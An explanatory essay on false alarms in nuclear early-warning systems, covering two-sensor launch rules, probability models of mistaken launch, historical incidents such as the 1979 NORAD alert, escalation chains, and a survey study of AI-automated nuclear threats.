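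Tension cannot serve as a launch detector because it does not depend on whether missiles are in the air. According to Barrett and colleagues, American forces spent 30 days on raised alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Anyone treating the crisis as a launch detector would have had a positive reading on every one of those days, yet no attack came. Such a detector has d and f both equal to 1, so the ratio d/f is 1 and a positive reading leaves the odds of an attack unchanged.

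A crisis makes an attack more likely, and an analyst may raise the base rate to reflect that. If the analyst then also treats the crisis as confirmation of a satellite report, the same evidence is counted twice. Barrett and colleagues similarly liken the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior, the probability an analyst assigns before looking at the sensor data.

Tension and sensor errors may not be independent either. In a crisis, both sides move forces, run exercises and perhaps jam each other's radars, all of which produce odd readings. Operators who expect an attack are also quicker to see one in the data. Even specific intelligence, such as an intercepted launch order, can mislead if the analysts reading it already know that a satellite has reported a launch.

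In a crisis, NORAD was prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. This weakened the rule further, because a failed sensor would then count towards a launch instead of preventing one. If each of the two sensors had such an outage on 1 day in 1,000, only about 4 per cent of crisis warnings in the illustration would be correct.

Blair's account is hard to verify because NORAD's actual criteria were secret. He was also a critic of launch on warning, though the National Security Archive considers him the best-informed one. Barrett and colleagues also cite a stricter version from Barbara Marsh's 1985 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, in which high confidence required more than one radar to confirm the satellite report. The two versions may describe different circumstances, since the appendix applies the looser standard mainly to crises. Both versions concern the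 Cold War. The 2011 instruction, in the passages Hayes quotes, bases dual phenomenology on infrared and radar alone, but it also directs warning staff to give NORAD's commander "all source information", so intelligence still reaches the person who makes the assessment.

Russian practice seems to have included a partial remedy. According to a study of Russian forces edited by Pavel Podvig and quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Russia's system could send a missile-attack signal on radar data alone, but the criteria for identifying a target might then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time somewhat longer. If a force has to give up one condition, making the other harder to satisfy is a sensible precaution. Longer tracking would help with a research rocket heading out to sea, but not with false data inside the radar's own computer.

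### China and the fused verdict

China now has the equipment for dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, cite Pentagon assessments that China operates several large radars and a set of infrared satellites, which could support a counterstrike before an enemy's warheads detonate. They think China probably does not require confirmation from both kinds of sensor before launching.

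The evidence from China is indirect and concerns priorities more than procedures. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, stresses rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and contains very little about false alarms. An analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, published in 2018, found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing an attack, unlike their American counterparts. In 2025 an official account praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

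A 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Engineers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false detections by infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and another group proposed combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. Both approaches improve a single sensor, which lowers f without adding a separate condition.

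Other Chinese researchers, linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a system that combines readings from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. In related studies, researchers trained a model to produce a single output from the missile's measured features.

A simple example shows why a single output matters. Suppose a fusion program multiplies the odds of an attack by a factor for each sensor and raises the alarm when the product of the factors passes 1 million. A report from either of two detectors multiplies the odds by 9,900, and silence from either multiplies them by about 0.01. If both detectors report an attack, the product is about 98 million and the program raises the alarm. If only one does, the product is about 99 and the program stays below the threshold, as it would under an AND rule.

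Real readings vary in strength, though. If the program assigned a very bright infrared signal a factor of 200 million, the product would still be 2 million with the radar silent, and the alarm would sound. An AND rule would not have triggered it, because the radar detected nothing. A commander who receives only "attack, high confidence" cannot tell that one sensor produced the whole result and another contradicted it. In the first minutes after a launch, the radar could not yet have detected anything, so its silence is not evidence against an attack, and a weaker infrared signal would be enough to trigger the alarm.

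The multiplication also assumes that the two detectors err independently. If they share 1 per cent of their false alarms, a pair of reports multiplies the odds by about 970,000, not 98 million. The program would overstate the evidence a hundredfold and sound an alarm that the correct figure would not quite justify.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion has advantages. It can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails and speed up detection. If the probabilities are accurate, a fused score can do at least as well as any rule that first reduces each sensor's reading to a yes or no. But those probabilities include the chance of rare shared faults, for which nobody has good data. Dual phenomenology gives up some information to provide a check that still works when the probabilities are wrong.

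Richter and Tom say that research on fusion does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor requirement, and that secrecy rules out high confidence either way. Three kinds of evidence would change their view: signs that fused results are advisory rather than the basis for a nuclear launch, algorithms that assess each type of sensor separately, or more discussion of false alarms among Chinese leaders. They currently find little of any of these in Chinese military writing.

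The fusion research is probably the weakest part of their case, because the United States is moving in the same direction. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect American strategic warning to use artificial intelligence to fuse sensor data, partly to reduce false positives. If countries pursue fusion whether or not they require two sensors to agree, China's fusion research is weak evidence about whether it has that requirement. The emphasis on speed is stronger evidence, since waiting for a second sensor takes minutes. Even so, engineers publish algorithms far more readily than militaries publish launch procedures, so the lack of any mention of a requirement in the open literature is only a modest reason to think that none exists.

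### Choosing what to improve

If a designer starts with two detectors joined by AND and finds that they share 1 per cent of their false alarms, the designer can spend money in several ways. In each row with a third detector, all three must report.

| Change to the system | Real attacks missed | Chance that a joint warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2% | 49% |
| **Add a third detector exposed to the same shared faults** | 3% | 49% |
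| **Halve each detector's false-alarm rate** | 2% | 66% |
| **Cut the shared portion of false alarms to 0.1%** | 2% | 90% |
| **Add a third detector that shares nothing with the others** | 3% | 99.99% |

How much an added condition helps depends on how independently the conditions can fail, and their number is a very poor guide to that. Requiring agreement from a third detector on the same computer as the others makes a warning no more trustworthy and causes more missed attacks. If the third detector has its own computer, data line and crew, it almost eliminates false warnings.

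The direct sensor feeds that let SAC officers doubt NORAD's picture in 1979 were valuable for this reason. A fused system can keep the same protection if it shows decision-makers each sensor's result separately, alongside the combined score. The separate results have to reach the display by separate routes, because a shared processor can introduce the same error into all of them.

Testing would take too long to reveal the size of the overlap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two detectors share less than 1 per cent of their false alarms, engineers would need to observe about 300 false alarms in one without a single match in the other, which would take some 8,200 years at the illustration's rate. They can instead trace each condition from its sensor to the commander's screen and look for every computer, cable, data file and person that both paths use.

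## How likely is a launch in response to a false alarm?

NORAD released yearly counts of its alarms for 1977 to 1983, and researchers have used them to estimate how often a false alarm might end in a launch. Each estimate is the frequency of alarms multiplied by the chance that all the safeguards fail. The counts give the frequency for those seven years, but there is much less evidence about the safeguards because no leader has ever launched.

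### The yearly counts

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, set out NORAD's figures. Marsh was a Navy lieutenant, and this was her master's thesis.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences about a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
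| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences about a possible threat rose almost sixfold, but Marsh did not conclude that the danger had grown as much. NORAD was still calibrating new, more sensitive detectors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The last column shows four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. This matches Hart and Goldwater's count rather than GAO's five, and is further evidence that the alarm of 6 June 1980 did not lead to a threat assessment conference.

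### Marsh's two waiting times

In comparing launch on warning with launch under attack, Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, or one a year (her table covers seven years, so the rate is slightly lower). A president who launched on every such warning would start a war by mistake after about a year. She called this a lower bound on the wait, because a false alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

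Under launch under attack, two kinds of sensor have to give false alarms that overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which Marsh thought a launch order could be carried out. For intercontinental missiles, she took this to mean that the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance that the next one arrives within a time *k* is

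1 − e^(−λk), or nearly λk when λk is small

With one alarm a year, the chance of a second alarm within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051. The average wait for a matching pair is then 19,467 years, or 58,400 years for submarine missiles, which leave nine minutes for the second alarm. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

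Marsh's conclusion depends on the two alarms having unrelated causes. If 1 per cent of alarms came from a fault that affected both kinds of sensor, a matching pair would appear about once a century. Her data include two such common-cause failures, the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Officers caught both by checking the sensors themselves, a step that she describes in detail but leaves out of her formula.

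### When time runs out

A single alarm can also be dangerous if nobody can explain it before the deadline to launch. Marsh estimates that a second kind of sensor detects a missile 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after its launch, and that carrying out an order to retaliate takes three to six minutes. This leaves a president 14 to 21 minutes to decide if the missile is intercontinental, and at most three minutes if it comes from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore.

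Linn Sennott, a mathematician, and Brian Crissey modelled the risk of a launch in response to a false alarm in 1984. In their model, retaliation followed automatically if an alarm was still unresolved at the deadline. Marsh objected that they had counted display conferences as false alarms and left out the people who would make the decision. According to Barrett and colleagues, a 1986 study by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott estimated the chance that a serious alarm during a crisis, when leaders might feel great pressure to launch, would still be unresolved at the deadline. The study did not estimate how often crises occur.

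Let w be the time available for a decision and y the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

exp(−w/y)

Suppose there are 150 alarms a year and each takes a minute to resolve on average. With ten minutes to decide, about one alarm would remain unresolved every 147 years. With five minutes, about one would remain unresolved every year.

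These figures are sensitive to y. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* puts the average between one and six minutes, with 3.5 the most likely value. The table applies the formula to 150 alarms a year.

| Average time to resolve an alarm | Unresolved a year, 20 minutes to decide | Unresolved a year, 10 minutes | Unresolved a year, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 minute** | 0.0000003 | 0.007 | 1 |
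| **3.5 minutes** | 0.5 | 9 | 36 |
| **6 minutes** | 5 | 28 | 65 |

In calm times, commanders would dismiss most of these alarms because they would not believe an unexplained report from one kind of sensor, but they might believe it in a crisis. At this rate, a 30-day crisis would contain about 12 alarms. If commanders have five minutes to decide, the chance that at least one alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is about 8 per cent when alarms take an average of one minute to resolve, and about 95 per cent when they take an average of 3.5 minutes.

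The exponential distribution is also a guess, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it needs checking against data. It implies that officers who have spent five minutes on an alarm are no closer to resolving it than when they began. That may be too pessimistic for a stray radar track, which officers can follow until it disappears, and too optimistic for a computer fault that nobody understands.

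Sennott also studied false alarms that overlap. A second alarm that begins before anyone has explained the first can look like confirmation. If there are x alarms a year and each lasts y minutes on average, an alarm is open for about xy minutes a year. The expected number of new alarms that begin during that time is

x²y / 525,600

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. For alarms that last 3.5 minutes on average, the 43 conferences of 1977 would give an overlap about once in 81 years, and the 255 of 1983 would give one about every two years. Because x is squared, six times as many alarms produce about 35 times as many overlaps.

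### Barrett's fault tree

Barrett and colleagues combined these ideas in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In their tree, alarms arrive at random at a steady rate, and each safeguard stops some of them. For each type of alarm, the rate of mistaken launches is the rate of alarms multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails. Adding the types together gives

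x = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where xᵢ is the yearly rate of alarms of type i and each p is the chance that one safeguard fails. The probability of at least one launch in a year is then 1 − e^(−x). For illustration, suppose there are two serious alarms a year, 1 in 50 reaches the president, and a president launches on 1 in 10 of those. The rate is 2 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.004 launches a year.

The tree has three types of alarm: an ordinary false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a lesser alarm that remains unresolved during a crisis, and a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. The third type turned out to matter little. In the model's median estimates, terrorist attacks reach a national leader only 0.0006 times a year, compared with about 0.01 times for ordinary alarms. This assumes that terrorists do not time an attack to coincide with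 a crisis.

The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range:

- **Display conferences:** one of the seven yearly counts from 43 to 255, all equally likely.
- **Threat assessment conferences:** none or two a year, in proportion to the seven years of data.
- **Crises:** most likely one every 50 years and at most three, each lasting 13 to 30 days.
- **Decision time in Russia:** most likely 16 minutes for an intercontinental missile if one kind of sensor is enough, 11 if both must report, and effectively none for a missile from a nearby submarine.

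There is almost no data on how likely a leader would be to launch in response to a false alarm. One study started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which a leader had received a serious warning and not launched. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). The study counted one case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average of one in three, and none during crises, which gives one in two.

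### The estimates

The median estimate of the probability that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm is 0.009 per year, or about 1 in 110. The mean is 0.02, because a minority of runs produced much higher values. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.07. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only in a crisis, the median falls to 0.003 and the mean to 0.01. These figures come from the preprint of June 2013, which carries a warning that the published article "differs significantly", so the final figures may be different.

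The interval is too wide to show whether the danger is remote or pressing. If the annual probability is constant, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years is 1 per cent at an annual probability of 0.0002, 36 per cent at 0.009, and 97 per cent at 0.07.

Barrett and colleagues also modelled two ways to reduce the risk. One is to keep missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles take as long to arrive as intercontinental ones. The other, which Pavel Podvig proposed, is to lower the alert level of the missile forces part of the time without letting the other side detect when. The table gives the median annual probability of a mistaken launch.

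| Measure | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| **One country moves its submarines away** | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| **Both countries move them** | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| **One country lowers its alert half the time** | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| **Both countries lower it half the time** | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines away lengthens w, the time available to decide. When there is almost no time, nearly every alarm about a submarine missile outlasts the deadline, but only about 1 per cent do when there are 16 minutes and an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average to resolve. The other country has to believe that the submarines have gone, which is hard to show because navies keep their submarines' positions secret. A country could also exploit that belief by bringing its submarines back for a surprise attack.

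The benefit of lowering the alert follows directly from the model's assumption that a force at lowered alert never launches on a false alarm. If both countries spend half their time in that state, the modeled risk halves. The plan would be dangerous if one country learned to detect the other's alert level first, because it could then attack while the other's alert was lowered.

### How far to trust the numbers

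Barrett and colleagues used old American data to estimate the false-alarm rates of both the United States and Russia. NORAD has not released its rates since the mid-1980s, and there is no comparable public series for Russia. They assumed that the Russian system was similar enough for the American figures to apply, and that neither country's rate had changed much in 30 years.

Better counts of serious alarms would improve the calm-time estimate less than one might expect, as a rough reconstruction shows. If each country had six serious alarms every seven years, the two together would have had about 63 between 1975 and 2012. If none of those reached a national leader, the rule for events that have never happened gives a 1 in 65 chance that an alarm would. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 1/65, and then by the one-in-three chance of a launch, gives about 0.009 a year. If alarms were half as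 frequent, there would have been only about 32, so the estimated chance of one reaching a leader would nearly double and the result would barely change. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in their full model, where cutting the alarm rate reduced the risk less than proportionally.

The calm-time estimate depends largely on the length of the record and the assumed one-in-three chance of a launch. If a leader would launch on only 1 in 1,000 such warnings, the estimate would fall to roughly 1 in 38,000 a year. The model also seems to assume that no past alarm reached a leader, although Barrett and colleagues say elsewhere that the Norwegian rocket alarm did. Counting that alarm would double the calm-time estimate.

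The crisis estimate looks even less secure. In the model, the two countries are in crisis for an average of about 14 hours a year, yet those hours account for half the total risk. The mean risk from crises is about 0.01 a year, and crises occur about 0.027 times a year, which implies roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises (between two and five, allowing for rounding). This may be right, but it comes mostly from the assumed even chance that a leader would launch, for which there is no evidence.

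The model also treats its uncertain inputs as independent except where it specifies a link, but a fault that disrupts the sensors may also slow the officers trying to resolve the alarm.

Barrett and colleagues thought that some of their inputs were too high, including the frequency of crises, which they estimated mainly from the Cold War. They also noted that the model leaves out many possible failures, which would make its total too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

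They tested their result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without a mistaken launch. That record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a constant annual probability above 0.08, and extending it to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 0.06. The test is too weak to separate their high estimates from their low ones. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* makes a similar point about nuclear war from any cause. He counts three crises in which nuclear war was a serious possibility (Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil in 1999) and finds the record still consistent with one nuclear war every 100 years. With only three such crises, none of which led to nuclear war, the upper limit on the chance of nuclear war in each is about 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

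Agreement with other estimates also gives little reassurance. The cryptographer Martin Hellman earlier put the chance that nuclear deterrence fails at about 1 per cent a year, close to Barrett's median. But his figure covers every way a nuclear war could start, so if both estimates were right, false alarms would account for nearly all of the risk. The two estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman's work. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman sees promise in applying engineers' methods to deterrence but says this still needs a great deal of research.

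Two of the researchers who built the 2013 model were more cautious five years later. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 routes to nuclear war and collects 60 historical incidents, but gives no probability because that would have required "considerable guesswork". The researchers would have had to judge how close each incident came to war. Some specialists think many came close, while others think none has since 1945.

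A National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion in 2023. It made no estimate of its own, found little direct evidence for any probability of nuclear war, and doubted that an overall figure would be much use to policymakers. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of a book on the risk of deterrence failure, Scouras also thinks that no single method is enough.

The committee noted that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating absolute risks. In the model, the chance that a leader would launch multiplies the risk both before and after a change in policy, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. Lowering the alert level half the time would halve the risk of a mistaken launch whether leaders launch on one serious warning in three or one in 1,000. The effect of moving submarines still depends on how quickly officers resolve alarms,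 which historical records or exercises could help to measure. Neither comparison includes any change in the chance of a deliberate attack, and defenders of prompt launch would object to that omission first.

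## What happens on the receiving end of a mistaken launch?

Barrett's fault tree ends when a leader orders a launch on a false alarm. The target country then receives a correct warning of attack. Its satellites detect real exhaust plumes and its radars track real warheads, which satisfies a rule that requires both to agree. Better detectors cannot help this country, because its rule tests whether an attack is under way, not whether the attacker meant to start one.

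If the other side launched by mistake, the checks that ended earlier false alarms would support the warning, because the sensors would detect real missiles. In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, officers compared NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, which showed no missiles.

### How two launch rules become one

Suppose two hostile countries each require satellites and radars to agree, and leaders in both always launch when they do. Let S₁ and R₁ be the first country's conditions, and S₂ and R₂ the second's. A launch by either country makes both of the other's conditions true, so both forces fire if

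(S₁ AND R₁) OR (S₂ AND R₂)

Each government chose an AND rule, so it launches only if both of its detectors report an attack. The two countries' rules combine as an OR, because a mistaken launch by either one starts an exchange. In the earlier illustration, two detectors that share 1 per cent of their false alarms jointly report a nonexistent attack about once in 2,700 years. If two such countries faced each other, a mistaken exchange would happen about once in 1,400 years. If one of them relied on a single detector with a false alarm every 27 years, an exchange would happen about that often, however careful the other country was.

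Retaliation also makes it harder for the first country to discover its error. Once the other side fires back, the first country's sensors detect real missiles. These would seem to confirm the original false alarm, even to leaders who had begun to doubt it.

Real leaders would not always launch, so these intervals are too short. But past false alarms ended because people doubted the warning, and a leader facing a real attack would have much less reason to doubt it.

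### One missile, minute by minute

Suppose a single intercontinental missile leaves its silo by accident and heads for an American missile field. The table is based on the American warning timetable, an assumed 30-minute flight, and Marsh's estimate that carrying out a launch order takes three to six minutes.

| Minutes after launch | What American commanders learn | State of the rule |
|---|---|---|
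| **1** | Satellites detect a hot plume | S is true |
| **4** | Warning teams report how confident they are in the threat | S is true |
| **10** | Radars confirm the missile, and its track leads to the missile field | S and R are true |
| **24 to 27** | The last chance to order a launch before impact is passing | Only O is missing |
| **30** | A nuclear warhead explodes | The attack is beyond doubt |

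In March 1980, waiting resolved an alarm over real Soviet missiles, which turned out to be heading for Kamchatka. When a missile has been launched at a country by mistake, waiting instead strengthens the evidence of an attack, because the missile's track keeps pointing at the target.

The number of missiles is the best clue that a launch is a mistake. According to the National Security Archive, American warning satellites could help distinguish a test from an attack by the number of launches and their trajectories. A missile launched by accident would have the trajectory of an attack, but there would be fewer missiles than in a real one. An American president would lose very little by waiting for a single warhead to explode before responding, unless it was the high-altitude blast that Russian planners feared in 1995 as the opening of a larger attack.

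If a country launches in response to a false alarm, the size of the attack won't suggest to the target that it was a mistake. Leaders who believe they are retaliating may fire hundreds of missiles, and to the target this looks just like a deliberate first strike.

Warheads launched by mistake would destroy the same silos as warheads launched deliberately, but the sender's intentions affect what happens next. A government that has launched by mistake may want to stop, and a counterattack would give it a reason to fire its remaining weapons. The best response therefore depends on whether the launch was intended, which satellites and radars cannot measure.

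### What the sender could do

Missiles on test flights carry explosive charges so that safety officers can destroy one that strays. Operational American missiles have no such device, so after a mistaken launch the United States could do little except explain the error to the target country. The usual objection to fitting one is that an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to stop a genuine retaliation in flight.

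Washington and Moscow have had a direct link for written messages since 1963. Under a 1971 agreement, each must immediately tell the other about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and must try to make the weapon harmless. These duties are well suited to a launch caused by a fault, because the country responsible knows at once that something has gone wrong. They are less useful when leaders launch in response to a false alarm, because those leaders do not yet know that they have made a mistake.

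Suppose a false alarm indicates that missiles will land in 30 minutes, and leaders fire back after 15. They may become certain of their error only at minute 30, when nothing lands. Their own missiles will land at minute 45, and the other side's last chance to order a launch comes between minutes 39 and 42. That leaves about ten minutes for a message admitting the error to arrive and be believed.

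A deliberate attacker might send the same message. By Bayes' rule, the message multiplies the odds of a mistake by

P(message | mistake) / P(message | deliberate attack)

A hotline message saying that a launch was a mistake is stronger evidence if a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to send it. If a country that launched by mistake would get the message through 80 per cent of the time and an attacker would send it 40 per cent of the time, the message only doubles the odds that the launch was a mistake. If the attacker would send it 1 per cent of the time, those odds rise 80-fold. An attacker gains little by lying about one missile but a great deal by persuading its victim to hold fire while hundreds are on the way. The message is therefore most convincing after a small launch, when the target already has good reasons to wait.

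A sender can make the message more believable by doing something that would put a real attacker at a disadvantage, such as keeping its bombers on the ground where satellites can see them, but ten minutes is very little time to arrange this.

### The Soviet protest of 1979

A false alarm can frighten the other side even if nobody launches a missile. Commanders who receive a warning may send up fighters and start bomber engines to protect their forces, and an adversary may mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

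On 9 November 1979, test data on NORAD's live displays caused a false American alert, and Moscow protested. Vance (1979), the secretary of state, reported to President Carter on 13 November that the Soviet ambassador had delivered an oral message that day from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. (Some later accounts date the message to 14 November.) Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was also disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary about the alert. He said the world could find itself on the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing.

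No warning system could meet the demand for perfection, and the Soviet Union's own satellites failed to meet it four years later. The complaint about Carter was harder to answer, because American officers could take precautions that Moscow might notice before the president knew there was anything to explain.

American officials disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the protest "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and recommended a sharp reply. He feared the campaign could affect NATO's December decision on new nuclear missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave allies a similar warning and assured them that the fighters had carried no nuclear weapons.

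Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it unwise to look for hidden motives. In a memo of 16 November, he asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn that a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air.

His view did not prevail. The National Security Archive records that the United States replied on 4 December, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviets answered that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to start an argument.

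The Soviet news agency TASS was making the same points in public by 15 November, which gave Odom's suspicion some support. But the protest could be both useful propaganda and a sincere worry, and Shulman's question deserved an answer either way. Assurances about control did not answer it, because Soviet officers would have had to judge the American aircraft without knowing why they had taken off. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alert before newspapers reported it, and there is no sign that Soviet forces reacted.

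After the false alarms of June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and set off a "chain reaction". A defense official could not rule it out. He said he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

### How long can a chain of alerts get?

Suppose each alert provokes *m* further alerts on average. The first alert leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*², and so on, so the expected length of the chain is

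1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

for *m* below 1. The chain has two steps on average if *m* is 0.5, and ten if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the chain need not end. Small changes matter most near 1, where a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average length to 20.

The two countries may not react equally strongly. Suppose each alert by the second country provokes an average of *m*₁ alerts by the first, and each alert by the first provokes an average of *m*₂ by the second. The chain has a finite expected length as long as *m*₁ × *m*₂ is below 1, so restraint by one country can offset a strong reaction by the other. For example, if *m*₁ is 1.5 and *m*₂ is 0.4, the product is 0.6, and an alert that starts in the first country leads to a chain of 3.5 alerts on average, counting the first.

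The known chains of reactions have been short. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 raised American readiness, but there is no record of a Soviet response. A longer chain may have formed during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Acton (2020) writes in *Is It a Nuke?* that the United States wrongly believed Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to begin its own.

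In November 1983, Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) traces part of the scare to VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing fears, so its assessments reflected those fears.

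American intelligence saw signs of the Soviet alert. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* describes a squadron in East Germany that asked to leave off its jamming pods because of "an unexpected weight and balance problem", which suggested that its aircraft were carrying something unusual. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising American readiness, and the escalation went no further. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. A declassified American review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger".

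These cases are too few to estimate *m*, and governments keep many alerts secret. The model also counts alerts without measuring their size, so it treats a bomber starting its engines the same as a whole missile force preparing to fire. Most importantly, *m* probably rises in a crisis, when both sides watch each other closely and expect the worst, so the short chains seen in calmer years are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

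### When a conventional weapon looks nuclear

The American alert of 1973 involved a mistake about warheads, not launches. Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, studies such mistakes, which he calls "warhead ambiguity". Many aircraft and missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and others closely resemble a nuclear version. He calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the reverse a false negative.

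By the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union had shipped about 80 coastal defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. Acton notes that American intelligence spotted the missiles but thought they were conventional, a false negative, so the plans for invading Cuba badly underestimated the defences. During the crisis, American leaders also assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba carried nuclear weapons. More recently, North Korea described a 2017 exercise with American B-1B bombers as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994.

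Most of the debate concerns a conventional missile already in flight. Satellites and radars cannot tell what it is carrying, so it satisfies both conditions of a two-sensor rule even though nobody has launched a nuclear attack. Optimists argue that a country such as Russia would have no reason to respond before impact, because a small attack would not threaten its ability to retaliate. Pessimists reply that the target might expect a larger attack to follow. The optimists have the stronger case when there are only a few missiles, since the target loses little by waiting, but their case weakens if the missiles are heading for command centres or warning radars.

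Acton considers the period before launch more dangerous than the period after it. A missile in flight leaves minutes for a decision, but a mobile launcher may sit in the field for weeks, giving the other side time to threaten, move forces or attack it. He says only the United States and Russia can launch before incoming warheads explode, though China may be developing this ability. However, any nuclear-armed country can misjudge an aircraft or launcher.

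A false negative is also much more dangerous before launch. For example, the United States might destroy Chinese nuclear missiles that it believed were conventional. China could misread the purpose of this real, deliberate attack, conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it, and feel pressure to use its remaining nuclear missiles before losing them.

Acton doubts that governments will give up dual-use weapons, mainly because of the cost. He suggests that the United States, Russia and China declare which of their missiles and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or both, and agree not to build intercontinental missiles that could carry either kind of warhead. He also recommends verbal assurances when conventional forces move. An attacker could lie in either kind of statement, as it could over a hotline, but the other side would have years to check a peacetime declaration against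 what it observes.

### Does automation make a threat more convincing?

Lowther and McGiffin expect an adversary to show more restraint if it knows that a computer will retaliate. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested a more aggressive use of the same idea, asking whether a country could use an automated launch system to make others give way while it seized territory. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that does not deter a computer unless somebody programs it to take this into account. Giving a computer the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

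The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

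The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, they showed each of 800 members of the British public one of two versions, and they repeated this with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The second survey dropped the explicit statement that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

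| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected chance that Russia carries out the threat** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| **Willingness to back down** | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| **Expected chance of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

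In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Among MPs, automating the threat reduced support for defying it by about nine percentage points.

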